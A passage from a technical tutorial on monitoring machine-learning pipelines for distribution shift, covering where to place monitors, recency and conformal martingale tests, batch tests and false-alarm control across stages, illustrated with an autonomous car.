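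The ranking depends on the statistical test. The figures for the first four rows come from testing each component separately and applying the Bonferroni correction. With a single test of all components together, the untrained autoencoder did best when 1,000 images were used, detecting 61 per cent of the shifts compared with 50 per cent for the class probabilities.

Some shifts were hard to detect even with the winning combination. It detected weak noise in only 10 per cent of cases with 10,000 images, and the removal of a class in 40 per cent of cases with 1,000 images and 70 per cent with 10,000. The removal of a class is a pure label shift, so the theory guarantees that the predictions change, but not by how much. Removing a tenth of one class lowers its share only from about 10 to 9.1 per cent.

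A detected shift also did not always reduce accuracy. In a separate experiment with photographs of objects on a turntable, the classifier learned from views of one side and then received views of the other. The tests detected the shift, but accuracy did not fall.

### What to record at a stage

An operator can record what a stage does in several forms, including class probabilities. These forms differ in the access they require, which often determines the operator's choice when a stage comes from a supplier.

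| Form | What a change in it indicates | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Result passed to the next stage | The next stage receives different data | A log of the connection between the stages |
| Hidden layer | The network processes different patterns, whether or not its output changes | The inside of the network |
| Confidence score | The stage finds its inputs harder or easier than before | Output probabilities |
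| Explanation of the prediction | The stage's inputs contribute to its output in different proportions | The input features and the model itself |

The result that one stage passes to the next is more practical to monitor than a hidden layer because its meaning is fixed. A detector's box around a car, for example, still marks where the car is after engineers retrain the detector. The activations of a hidden layer can change meaning with each retraining, so the operator has to recompute the reference data.

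#### Hidden layers

Two studies from 2025 compared hidden layers with final outputs. Both measured how well a score separates individual unfamiliar images from familiar ones. This is anomaly detection, so their results apply only indirectly to shift monitoring.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) calculates the same score from every layer of several image classifiers. It reports the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image and a random familiar one in the right order, so guessing would give 50 per cent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the final layer reached 91.2 per cent on images very different from the training data, and the best hidden layer reached 96.0. The gap was larger for corrupted images of familiar objects, where the best hidden layer scored higher for all 19 types of corruption.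 For changed brightness, the best hidden layer reached 83.0 per cent and the final layer 56.5. For fog, they reached 96.7 and 71.3.

These figures overstate how well the hidden layers perform, because the researchers saw the answers before choosing the best layer and deciding whether a high or a low score should count as unfamiliar. Even so, the final layer scored higher in 8 of 24 comparisons across three network designs and four training collections. In one of them it scored 90.9 per cent, while the best hidden layer scored 76.1. When Guglielmo and Masana combined all layers without this hindsight, the best of their three methods averaged 89.0 per cent on the very different images, less than the final layer alone.

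*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) examined seven kinds of newer and larger vision models. For most, the final layer was the best single layer at detecting unfamiliar images, but combining it with a few selected hidden layers helped some models a great deal. The researchers measured the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones. For one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the combination reduced this share from 42.3 to 30.7 per cent on average over four collections of unfamiliar images, although on one of the four it rose from 37.4 to 45.6 per cent. For a larger version of CLIP the average barely changed, from 37.16 to 37.09 per cent, and classifiers of a similar design trained on labelled images also gained little.

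Their selection rule is practical because it needs no unfamiliar data. The rule is to score combinations of up to five layers on ordinary unlabelled images and keep the combination whose scores are most concentrated. The best combinations differed between training sets, so the layers need to be chosen separately for each system.

The best layer to monitor also depends on the type of shift. In Guglielmo and Masana's experiments, early layers were good candidates for detecting damaged images, and later ones were usually better at detecting new kinds of object. For a car, this would mean monitoring an early layer to detect a scratched lens and a late one to detect kinds of vehicle newer than the training data. An operator can also search for a layer that responds to one suspected cause of shift, as Hindy and colleagues did for brightness.

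The choice of layer matters less when more observations are available. A shift monitor pools many scores, so it can detect a shift even if each score is a poor indicator. Suppose a test ranks new images among a large reference sample, with a false alarm probability of 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the brightness change, it would need about 150 independent images with the final layer and fewer than ten with the best hidden layer. That difference hardly matters for a website that receives thousands of images an hour, but it could delay detection by several weeks in a car where each trip counts as one observation.

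#### Confidence scores

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) compared a late hidden layer with the class probabilities for detecting shift in batches of images. The experiment used ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, and shifts ranging from noise and rotation to photographs of unfamiliar things. With a common network and batches of ten images, the hidden layer separated shifted from normal batches with an AUROC of 72 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the class probabilities. With batches of 1,000 images, the class probabilities reached 100 per cent and the hidden layer 86 per cent.

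The results behind the averages differ widely between shifts. For the unfamiliar photographs, the hidden layer was clearly better than the class probabilities in small batches, with 97 per cent against 70 for 20 images. For a slight zoom that lowered the network's accuracy by less than two points, the hidden layer did no better than guessing even with 1,000 images, while the class probabilities were perfect at that batch size.

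Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own monitor reduces each prediction to a single confidence score. It stores ten thresholds and, for each, the smallest share of scores that would plausibly exceed it under normal conditions. It raises an alert when too few scores in a new batch exceed the thresholds. With batches of 50 images, its AUROC was 94 or 95 per cent on all three networks, compared with 82 to 89 per cent for the test on class probabilities.

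This monitor responds only to falling confidence. The language models described earlier, which grew more confident as the share of misleading passages rose, would not have triggered it. A test for changes in both directions avoids this problem. A confidence score also doesn't show which class the model chose, so the monitor can miss rush hour if the estimator is as confident about near cars as about distant ones.

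#### Explanations

The distribution of a model's predictions can stay the same while the reasons for those predictions change. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes monitoring the reasons using Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. The detector is a second model trained to distinguish explanations of old predictions from explanations of new ones. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no relevant change.

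In the simplest example, a model adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. The two ranges are then swapped. The sums keep the same distribution, so a monitor on the predictions detects nothing, but the explanations change because each number now contributes a different amount. In another example, the shift affects a feature that the model does not use. A test on the inputs raises an alert, although the explanations and predictions stay the same.

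The car's braking policy could improve if it used speed as well as distance. Suppose the owner begins to drive faster but also keeps a longer distance. The car may brake as often as before, but explanations of its decisions would show that speed now contributes more.

Explanations contain no evidence beyond what is already in the features and the model. They are useful because they discard irrelevant changes and make relevant ones easier to test. They do not detect a pure concept shift, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. Their study covers tabular data, and whether the method works for images or text was still an open question when they wrote it. In the car, the method is therefore a candidate for monitoring the braking policy but a doubtful choice for the object detector.

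### One result, two together, or one given another

An operator who tests each recorded quantity separately will miss changes in how the quantities relate to each other. Mougan and colleagues generated 50,000 pairs of independent numbers and then 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2. Each number on its own had the same distribution in both sets, so testing the first and second numbers separately gave no evidence of a change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). A test on the pairs can detect the difference.

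In a pipeline, the obvious pair is a stage's input and output, but for a stage that has not changed this adds less than one might expect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old distribution, written D here, splits into two parts:

D(I_1, I_2) = D(I_1) + average of D(I_2 given I_1).

If the stage produces I_2 from I_1 alone and has not changed, the second part is zero, and the pair contains exactly as much evidence as I_1. Monitoring the pair is useful when the stage itself may have changed, for example through a faulty software update or a bug like the one that sent Claude's requests to the wrong type of server. It is also useful when the stage has another input, or when the monitor on I_1 uses only a summary such as the average box size.

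Comparing a pair of results from two separate sources can reveal more. Suppose that, in the hardest case from the previous section, where 5 per cent of readings are wrong in each direction and the totals stay normal, the car also has a radar that measures the distance correctly. The radar's totals are normal too, so testing each source separately would not detect the shift. But the radar and the readings, which always agreed before the shift, now disagree on 10 per cent of trips. Real sensors occasionally disagree even when both work, so suppose instead that the shift raises the disagreement rate from 2 to 12 per cent. A monitor that raises an alert at six or more disagreements in a batch of 100 trips would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of a false alarm per batch and about a 98 per cent chance of detecting the shift.

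The joint test still reacts to harmless changes in traffic. When rush hour moves the true distances from 10/30/60 to 20/40/40, the radar and the readings change together, and so does the distribution of the pairs. A conditional test avoids this by comparing how often each reading occurs at a given radar distance. Those frequencies stay the same at rush hour and change when the estimator starts to make new errors. However, the conditional test needs more data. Only about 40 of 400 normal trips have a near object at the sampled moment, so evidence about near objects, which matter most, builds up slowly. If the first quantity is an image or a long list of objects, almost no value occurs twice, so the operator has to group similar values or use a model to predict the second quantity from the first.

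### A placement procedure for the car

1. **List the shifts worth detecting and the first result that each one changes.** A dirty lens and darkness change the images and then the boxes. Rush hour changes the number of boxes and the distance classes. A faulty update of the distance estimator changes the readings that a given box produces. Worn brake pads at first change none of these, so the operator needs labels or a brake inspection for them.

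2. **Rule out results that cannot show the change.** The operator calculates the estimator's confusion matrix from labelled reference trips. If two columns are nearly the same, the predicted class is a poor thing to monitor, and the class probabilities may do better.

3. **Begin with what the stages pass on, in as much detail as they provide.** For the detector, this means the number and size of the boxes and its confidence in each. For the estimator, it means the three class probabilities.

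4. **Pair results that should agree.** The best partner for the distance reading is the radar, because a lens or a detector that fails at night does not affect it. The conditional test is the better choice here, since traffic varies so much.

5. **Rehearse on stored trips.** The operator sets aside some normal trips, darkens or blurs their images, reruns all the stages and counts the trips that each candidate monitor needs before it raises an alert. The same rehearsal with changes that the car handles well, such as light rain, shows which monitors would be a nuisance. A hidden layer of the detector earns a place only if a rehearsed shift causes braking errors and the other monitors are too slow to detect it.

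If the rehearsal goes well, the car ends up with four monitors:

| Monitor | Should detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and detector confidence | Dirty lens, darkness | Faulty update of the estimator |
| Distance class probabilities | Rush hour, boxes that are too small | Errors that cancel |
| Distance reading given radar distance | Cancelling errors, faulty update | Errors that the radar shares |
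| Brake command | Braking more or less often | Wrong braking at the usual rate |

The operator does not monitor the raw images directly, because light and weather change them on almost every trip. The operator still stores a sample, because rehearsals and later repairs depend on it.

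## Building a shift test for one stage

In Luo and colleagues' shift test, a small neural network guesses which of two episodes is newer. If nothing has changed, its guesses should be right about half the time, so the test raises an alert when the network is right too often. Luo and colleagues ran the test on a robot's camera images. Hindy and colleagues apply the same test to every intermediate result and to the final action, changing only the data that the network receives.

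### The recency test step by step

Each episode supplies one observation. Luo and colleagues picked one random image from each taxiing run of their simulated aircraft. For the car's object detector, the observation could be the list of boxes and confidence scores it outputs at a random moment of the trip.

1. **Split the reference data.** The operator sets aside a random part of the reference episodes and divides the rest by date into an older and a more recent group. From 639 daytime runs, Luo and colleagues set aside 213 and formed 213 training pairs from the others.

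2. **Train the classifier.** It receives pairs of one older and one more recent episode in random order and learns to pick the more recent. The recording times supply the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything.

3. **Test a new episode.** The operator pairs it with a random episode from the part set aside, and the classifier guesses which of the two is newer.

4. **Update the score.** If S_n of the first n guesses were right, the score is

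   M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

It starts at 1. A right guess multiplies it by 2e/(1 + e), or 1.462, and a wrong one by 2/(1 + e), or 0.538.

5. **Compare the score with the threshold.** The test raises an alert as soon as M_n reaches 100.

6. **Retrain and repeat.** The new episode joins the more recent group, the classifier trains a little further, and the next episode goes through the same steps.

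The classifier has to make its prediction before it trains on the new episode, or it could memorise the answer. It has to keep training because nobody knows in advance what the shift will look like. When the car's lens first gets dirty, the predictions may be little better than chance. They improve as dirty images accumulate in the more recent group.

### Why false alarms are rare

Suppose the old and new episodes are exchangeable and the test has not used either episode of the current pair before. Call the two episodes a and b. Whatever happened on earlier trips, "a is old and b is new" and "b is old and a is new" are equally likely. The classifier receives the same two episodes in both cases and gives the same answer, which is right in one case and wrong in the other, so it is right with probability ½. (If a and b are identical, it has to guess at random.) This holds however good the classifier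 is, so a poor network delays detection but can't cause extra false alarms.

The expected effect of one guess on the score is then

½ · 2e/(1 + e) + ½ · 2/(1 + e) = 1.

Without a shift, the score's expected next value always equals its current value, which makes the score a martingale. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets 46 per cent of his money on every guess at even odds. The game is fair, so his fortune is unlikely to grow large.

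Doob's inequality makes this precise. For a non-negative martingale and any number of episodes N,

Pr(M_n reaches C for some n ≤ N) ≤ E[M_N] / C.

The expected score stays at its starting value of 1, so the right-hand side is 1/C. To see why the bound holds, suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as his fortune reaches C. Stopping a fair game early leaves his expected fortune at 1. If he reaches C with probability q, his expected fortune is at least qC, so q is at most 1/C. This holds for every N, so it covers the monitor's whole life. A threshold of 100 makes the test ε-sound with ε = 1 per cent.

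### How many episodes an alert takes

Twelve right guesses in a row bring the score to 95 and thirteen bring it to 140, so the test can't raise an alert before episode 13. One wrong guess delays the alert to episode 15, and two delay it to episode 18.

If the classifier is right with probability p, the logarithm of the score changes on average by

0.380p − 0.620(1 − p) = p − 0.620

per episode. The score therefore tends to grow only if the classifier is right more than 62 per cent of the time. Dividing ln 100, or 4.61, by this growth rate gives a rough estimate of the delay. The last column of the table shows what a gambler could achieve if he knew the classifier's accuracy and chose the best stake for it.

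| Accuracy of the guesses | Episodes until the alert, fixed stake | Episodes until the alert, best stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 7 |
| 90% | 16 to 17 | 13 |
| 80% | 26 | 24 |
| 70% | 58 | 56 |
| 60% | often no alert at all | 229 |

The fixed stake is ideal for a classifier that is right 73 per cent of the time but too large for a weak one. At 60 per cent accuracy, fewer than half of all monitors would ever raise an alert, even though the shift is real and permanent.

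Late stages can easily fall below the 62 per cent line because their results contain so little information. Suppose the car's monitor records one distance class per trip, and rush hour again moves the near/middle/far split from 10/30/60 to 20/40/40. In 38 per cent of pairs, both trips have the same reading and the classifier can only guess. In the rest, it does best by choosing the nearer reading as the newer one. It is then right in 61 per cent of all pairs, including the guesses, so the score tends to shrink even though "near" has become twice as common.

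The remedy is to summarize the whole trip instead of using a single reading. Each trip still counts as one data point, but its value can be the share of "near" readings or the average class probabilities over the trip.

### Fresh pairs and independent trips

Luo and colleagues state their false alarm bound for any exchangeable sequence of guesses that are each right half the time, but this condition is too weak to guarantee the bound. Suppose a single coin toss decided whether all guesses were right or all were wrong. The sequence would be exchangeable and each guess would be right with probability ½, but half of all monitors would raise a false alarm at episode 13. The bound requires each guess to be right with probability ½ regardless of whether the earlier guesses were right. To ensure this, the operator has to use each set-aside episode only once.

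Reusing old trips creates this kind of dependence between guesses. Suppose a classifier rates how new each trip looks and picks the one with the higher rating. If the operator compares every new trip with the same old one, and that old trip's rating is among the lowest 38 per cent, the classifier will be right more than 62 per cent of the time even without a shift. At least 38 per cent of such monitors would therefore eventually raise a false alarm. With ten old trips in random rotation, the figure is roughly 10 per cent, and with 200 the effect is negligible, as long as the rating rule stays the same.

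Because the monitor uses each old episode only once, it will eventually run out of them. With 213 set-aside trips and three new trips a day, it can run for ten weeks.

The test fails if the operator treats the frames of a single trip as independent observations. After a few frames, the classifier has learned what today's road looks like and can distinguish the next frame from one of last month's with near certainty. At ten frames a second, thirteen correct guesses take 1.3 seconds, so the monitor could raise a false alarm within seconds on almost any trip.

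Separate trips can be related too. After a week of rain, the last twenty trips resemble one another more than they resemble the reference data, and the test may raise an alert about a shift that ends when the weather clears. Luo and colleagues suggest counting each robot in a large fleet as a separate episode, which speeds up detection. This helps less with weather, because cars in the same storm don't provide independent observations. Trips from different regions and weeks are closer to independent.

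### Conformal martingales

Before the recency test, operators who wanted a lifelong limit on false alarms could use a conformal test martingale. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, describe how it works. The operator first chooses a formula that turns each observation into a single number. A common choice is the distance to the most similar other observation, which *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) writes as

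α_i = min over j ≠ i of d(φ(x_i), φ(x_j)),

where φ extracts features from an observation and d measures how different two sets of features are.

The test then ranks the newest number among all numbers so far. The newest number's conformal p-value is the share of numbers below it, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the newest observation is equally likely to take any rank, and the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a shift they tend to bunch together, for example near 1 if new observations are unusually far from everything else. A gambler can bet on this bunching by multiplying his fortune by 1 + η(p − ½) each time, with a stake η between −2 and 2. This factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so Doob's inequality limits false alarms as before.

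The method has two weaknesses. It can only detect shifts that affect the chosen number, whereas the recency test learns which shifts to detect. It also adds each new observation to the collection it uses to rank later ones, so after a shift the collection fills with shifted data and new shifted observations no longer look unusual.

Keeping the reference sample fixed solves the second problem but brings back the dependence that comes from reuse. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out how to correct for it exactly. If the reference sample contains n numbers, they divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. The first new number is equally likely to fall into any gap. After that, a gap that has caught many new numbers is probably a wide one and will probably catch more. Without a shift, the probability that the t-th new number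 falls into gap j is

(1 + N_j) / (n + t),

where N_j counts the earlier new numbers in that gap. With nine reference trips there are ten gaps. If four of the first ten new trips landed in the same gap, the probability that the eleventh does too is 5/20, or 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent at the start. A gambler who plays at these corrected odds can reuse the reference sample indefinitely and keep the 1/C bound.

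Kuang and Xia tested this on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, monitoring an image classifier's uncertainty. With 20 clean reference images, their test detected 80 per cent of the shifts within 28 corrupted images. An ordinary conformal martingale took 176 to reach the same rate. An earlier fixed-reference test, which adds a safety margin for uncertainty about the reference distribution, did not reach that rate within 5,000.

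They also prove that a small reference sample limits how well any test can detect a shift if its false alarm guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. The limit exists because new trips add no information about the old distribution. Suppose the monitored number is normally distributed, its mean shifts by half a standard deviation, and the operator allows a 1 per cent false alarm probability. With 20 reference trips, no such test can detect the shift with a probability above 46 per cent, even if it runs forever. With 100, the maximum is 99.6 per cent.

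### The experiments of Luo and colleagues

Luo and colleagues compared their recency test with two conformal martingales, one on raw images and one on features from a neural network. All three used a threshold of 100. In the change from day to night described earlier, the recency test detected the shift in all 100 trials, taking 14.45 taxiing runs on average, compared with 161 and 37 for the two martingales. The minimum is 13 runs, so the classifier made less than one wrong guess per trial on average.

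An aircraft steered by a network trained on morning images consistently failed to follow the runway after about 6:20 p.m. On average, the recency test raised its alert at 5:12 p.m. and the conformal test on features at 5:30. The conformal test on raw images raised its alert at 7:25, about an hour too late.

The classifier had an advantage in this experiment because it could learn what a change in daylight looks like before the evening began. Its older training images came from the morning and its more recent ones from later in the day. A second experiment better shows how the test handles an unexpected shift. The reference runs all had the normal camera angle, and in every new run the camera had been knocked slightly askew. The test still detected the shift in all 100 trials, but it took 21.8 runs on average.

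In 300 trials of 200 runs each, all without shift, the recency test raised two false alarms, at runs 44 and 57. That is 0.67 per cent of trials, below the limit of 1 per cent. Two alarms are too few to measure the rate well, and a true rate of 2 per cent would also fit. The reason to trust the guarantee is the proof, provided that its conditions hold.

In the hardware test with the docking robot, the alert at run 21 corresponds to 18 right guesses and 3 wrong ones. The formula gives a score of 99.3 after run 20, just below the alert threshold. The test had only 30 clean runs for reference. If Luo and colleagues divided them in the same proportions as the aircraft data, they had to reuse about ten old runs across more than twenty comparisons, and the 1 per cent bound would not strictly apply.

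On standard image collections, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Across 15 types of corruption of CIFAR-10 images, the recency test needed 59.4 images on average, against 128.0 and 79.0 for the conformal tests, and it was the fastest for 9 of the 15. For strong JPEG compression, which is hard to see in tiny pictures, it needed 316 images, while the conformal test on features needed 36. A classifier that starts from scratch needs many examples to learn a subtle difference, whereas a network already trained on similar pictures may already be sensitive to it.

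Hindy and colleagues found a similar advantage with their noisy aircraft images, on which a conformal test took 38 runs instead of 15.

### Shifts that begin late

In every experiment with a shift, the change began with the first new episode. A real car may drive normally for months first, and during that time the score shrinks. When the classifier guesses at chance, the score's natural logarithm falls by 0.12 per trip on average, so after 200 normal trips the score is typically around 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Because the score has to rise from there, a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time after the shift would need about 100 trips to trigger an alert, instead of the 16 it needs when the shift is present from the start. After 1,000 normal trips it would need about 450.

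Resetting the score to 1 whenever it gets low would remove the delay but also the guarantee, because a gambler who keeps receiving free money will eventually reach any fortune. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found a way to restart without free money. They divide the one starting coin among many gamblers, each of whom holds on to his share until his own starting day. The gambler who starts on day s receives

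π_s = ln 2 · (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

The shares add up to 1, so the 1/C bound still holds for the combined fortune. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing before it and only has to make up for his small share. Combining this allocation with the fixed stake of the recency test would give a delay at 90 per cent accuracy of about 49 trips after 200 normal trips and about 56 after 1,000.

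Liu and colleagues applied the idea to the fixed-reference test with the safety margin. They also let each gambler adjust his stake, so the operator only has to set the permitted error rates. When corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, their version detected the shift after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the original. Its delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no test with a lifelong limit on false alarms can do fundamentally better.

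Ordinary conformal martingales have the same problem. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In a simulation with a mean shift of 1.2 standard deviations, a restarted version detected the latest-occurring changes about 350 times faster. They also show that if all shares add up to at most 1, the test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If every gambler receives a share of 1, the test controls only the average run length, but the delay no longer has to grow with the time before the change.

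### Better stakes and better guesses

In the recency test, the gambler may stake a different fraction λ of his fortune on each guess, so that a right guess multiplies the score by 1 + λ and a wrong one by 1 − λ. The game remains fair as long as λ depends only on the past. He can stake more when the classifier has been right 90 per cent of the time, and can still make progress at 60 per cent by staking less.

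Most published tests adjust the stake with an algorithm called Online Newton Step but cap it at half the fortune, as Chen and Wang (2025) note in *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*. The cap protects the gambler from losing nearly everything on a single outcome. Chen and Wang replace it with a penalty that grows as the stake approaches the whole fortune, so the gambler can bet more when the evidence is strong. For a recency classifier that is always right, a stake of one half would give an alert after 12 episodes, and a stake close to the whole fortune would give one after 7. They tested their method on detecting machine-written text and comparing classifiers of facial expressions, so its benefit for monitoring a pipeline is still an extrapolation.

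A recency guess also discards information, because a confident right answer counts no more than a lucky one. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, keep the classifier's numerical output. At each step they retrain a classifier f to separate the data before a suspected change from the data after it. The gambler's return on the next observation X_t is

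r_t = f(X_t) − average of f over a calibration set,

and the score follows M_t = (1 + M_(t−1))(1 + λr_t), starting from 0. The added 1 is a new gambler with a full coin at every step, so the test limits the average run length and will eventually raise a false alarm. Even this limit is exact only for a very large calibration set, although 30 observations were enough in their experiments. The classifier must never train on the calibration set.

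Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by an AI system. In each case, the fastest practical monitor learned what to look for. In one experiment, the share of reviews mentioning a restaurant's ambiance rose from 52 to 88 per cent. A fixed monitor designed to detect mentions of ambiance was still slow, because its designers had to describe the shift in a few example sentences, which matched the data poorly. Even an operator who knows what will change may therefore do better with a classifier that learns from the stream.

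If the operator already has examples of likely shifts, the classifier can learn them before deployment. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, train one classifier on stored samples of normal data and of each suspected shift. The blurred and darkened trips from the rehearsal described earlier could serve as the shift samples. During deployment, the gambler bets that the next observation will receive the shift label that has come up most often so far, so the test also indicates which kind of shift has occurred. Its guarantee assumes that the classifier labels normal data as normal more often than as anything else, and the test may miss a shift that resembles none of the samples.

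All these tests can react to harmless shifts. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a weighted conformal martingale meant to reduce this problem by adapting to mild changes and raising alerts only for severe ones.

### When a batch test is enough

A batch test, like the earlier one on 400 trips, evaluates a fixed number of new episodes all at once. Rabanser and colleagues used several such tests in their comparison of representations.

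The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** works on one number at a time, such as the detector's confidence. For every value z, it compares the share of old observations at or below z with the share of new ones, and its statistic is the largest gap:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

With 400 new trips, a much larger reference sample and a false alarm probability of 5 per cent, a gap of about 7 percentage points triggers an alert. If a stage produces several numbers, the operator tests each one separately and applies the Bonferroni correction.

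**Maximum mean discrepancy** compares whole lists of numbers at once, so it can also detect changes in how they relate to each other. It uses a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average similarity among old + average similarity among new − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

Without a shift, old and new observations are as similar to each other as they are to others in their own group, so the result is close to zero. The operator shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large a value chance alone would produce. The test compares every pair of observations, so it becomes slow for large samples. Rabanser and colleagues used it only with up to 1,000 new images.

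The third option is the domain classifier from the same comparison. It trains on half of each sample, and a binomial test checks whether it beats chance on the other half. This is the batch version of the recency test, but it uses half of the data only for training, while the recency test uses every new episode first to test and then to train.

The size of the shift affects detection more than the choice among these tests. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, with 100 images, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on class probabilities detected 82 per cent of the large shifts but only 14 per cent of the small ones. With 10,000 images, they detected 54 per cent of the small ones.

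Sequential tests don't always detect shift faster. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a sequential betting test on 120 streams, using the same 500 reference scores for both. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took 27.5 steps on average to detect a shift, compared with 35.7 for the betting test, and was faster in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and shift. The comparison did not check either test's false alarm rate on independent data, so part of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's advantage may come from a looser threshold.

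A batch test is enough for a one-off question, such as whether a software update has changed the detector's boxes. It is also enough for checks on a fixed schedule if the operator divides the permitted false alarm probability among them. Suppose a fleet supplies 400 independent trips a month and the operator wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any false alarm in five years. Each of the 60 monthly tests may then have a false alarm probability of 0.017 per cent. If a quantity is normally 10 per cent, such as the share of trips on which the car is braking at the sampled moment, the alert threshold is a change of about 5.6 percentage points. A rise to 16 per cent would trigger an alert in about 58 per cent of batches, and a rise to 20 per cent in about 98 per cent. The recency test with its fixed stake failed to detect the same rise in "near" readings.

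For the car, monthly batch tests therefore suit the brake command and the rate at which the radar and the distance readings disagree. Both are simple quantities, and the operator knows in advance what a change would look like. The detector's boxes and confidences can change in many ways nobody has anticipated, so a recency test suits them better, preferably one with restarts and an adjustable stake.

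## Setting alert thresholds across several stages

Hindy and colleagues give every stage its own recency test, each with at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. But the operator has to deal with an alarm from any of them, and the chance that at least one of K tests raises a false alarm can be as high as K per cent.

The total false alarm rate depends on how much the tests' false alarms overlap. If they always occur together, the total stays at 1 per cent. If the tests are independent, it rises to as much as 3.0 per cent for three tests and 9.6 per cent for ten. It reaches the full K per cent only if no two tests ever raise a false alarm in the same deployment. Monitors in a pipeline all work on the same trips, so their false alarms probably overlap, but the operator doesn't know by how much. Hindy and colleagues leave combining correlated monitors to future work.

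### Dividing the false alarm probability

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, applied to monitors instead of pixels. To keep the total false alarm probability within 1 per cent, it allows each of K monitors a probability of 1/K per cent. Luo and colleagues' bound limits the false alarm probability to 1/C for a threshold of C, so every monitor needs a threshold of 100K.

| Monitors | Threshold for each | Trips until the alert, all guesses right | Trips until the alert, 75% of guesses right |
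|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13 | 35 |
| 3 | 300 | 16 | 44 |
| 4 | 400 | 16 | 46 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 19 | 53 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 25 | 71 |

A hundred times as many monitors only double the delay, because the score grows exponentially after a shift. With classifier accuracy p, its logarithm rises by p − 0.620 per trip on average, so the delay is roughly

(ln 100 + ln K) / (p − 0.620).

Each tenfold increase in K therefore adds the same number of trips, about 6 for a perfect classifier and 18 for one that is right 75 per cent of the time.

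Extra monitors add more trips when the evidence is weak. At 65 per cent accuracy, a single monitor needs about 154 trips, and using three adds another 37. All these figures are for a shift that is present from the first trip. If it begins later, the scores need restarts, as before.

### Averaging the scores

Dividing the false-alarm probability among the monitors is wasteful when several stages change together. A dirty lens alters the images, then the boxes and often the distance readings, but each monitor's score still has to reach the higher threshold by itself.

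A monitor can instead average the K scores and raise an alert when the average reaches 100. Without a shift, each score is a fair game, and so is their average. The average starts at 1, keeps an expected value of 1, and has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100. Averaging also never alerts later than the divided threshold, because the average is at least 100 whenever any one score reaches 100K.

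With three monitors and 75 per cent accuracy, the average takes about 35 trips if all three stages have shifted, compared with 44 for the divided threshold. If only one stage has shifted, the other two scores shrink towards zero and the average takes about 44 trips as well.

However, an alert from the average does not show which stage changed. The operator can look up the largest score, but the 1 per cent limit applies only to the claim that some stage has changed. A sensible compromise is to alert when the average reaches 100 and to attribute a change to a particular stage only when that stage's own score reaches 100K. This doesn't raise the probability of a false alarm, because a single score cannot reach 100K unless the average has reached 100.

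### Why correlated stages matter for the average

The divided threshold relies only on each monitor's own guarantee, since the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. It therefore works for any mixture of tests and any correlation between them. The average also requires that, without a shift, each score's expected next value equals its current value *given the history of all the monitors*. A score can meet this condition given its own history but fail it when the other monitors' histories are included.

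Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, demonstrate this with a conformal martingale. They generated random sequences of zeros and ones without any shift and stopped each one at the first run of five zeros. The martingale is fair when the decision to stop depends only on its p-values, but this stopping rule used the data themselves. If the martingale had still been fair, its average value at stopping would have been at most 1, but over 10,000 sequences it was 1.39.

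Correlated stages can cause the same problem. Suppose the monitor on the boxes updates right after each trip and the one on the distance readings updates a day later. Today's boxes then contain information about tomorrow's update, because the readings come from the boxes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, give the extreme case, in which one data stream repeats another one step later.

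The recency test has a less obvious version of the problem. If each monitor draws its own set-aside trips for comparison, the distance monitor will eventually use a trip that the box monitor has already used. The box monitor's earlier guess contains information about how new that trip looks, so the distance monitor's guess no longer has an even chance of being right given the whole history.

The remedy is to draw one set-aside trip for each new trip, give the same pair to every monitor, and update all scores at the same time. Neither trip is then already in any monitor's history, so the symmetry argument for a single test applies to every monitor. The monitors' predictions about the same pair may be correlated, but this isn't a problem because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated.

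If the condition fails, the average's false alarm probability is still at most K per cent, because the average cannot reach 100 unless at least one score does.

Choe and Ramdas also offer a correction for scores that can't meet the condition. It replaces each score with

(m − 1 − ln m) / (ln m)²,

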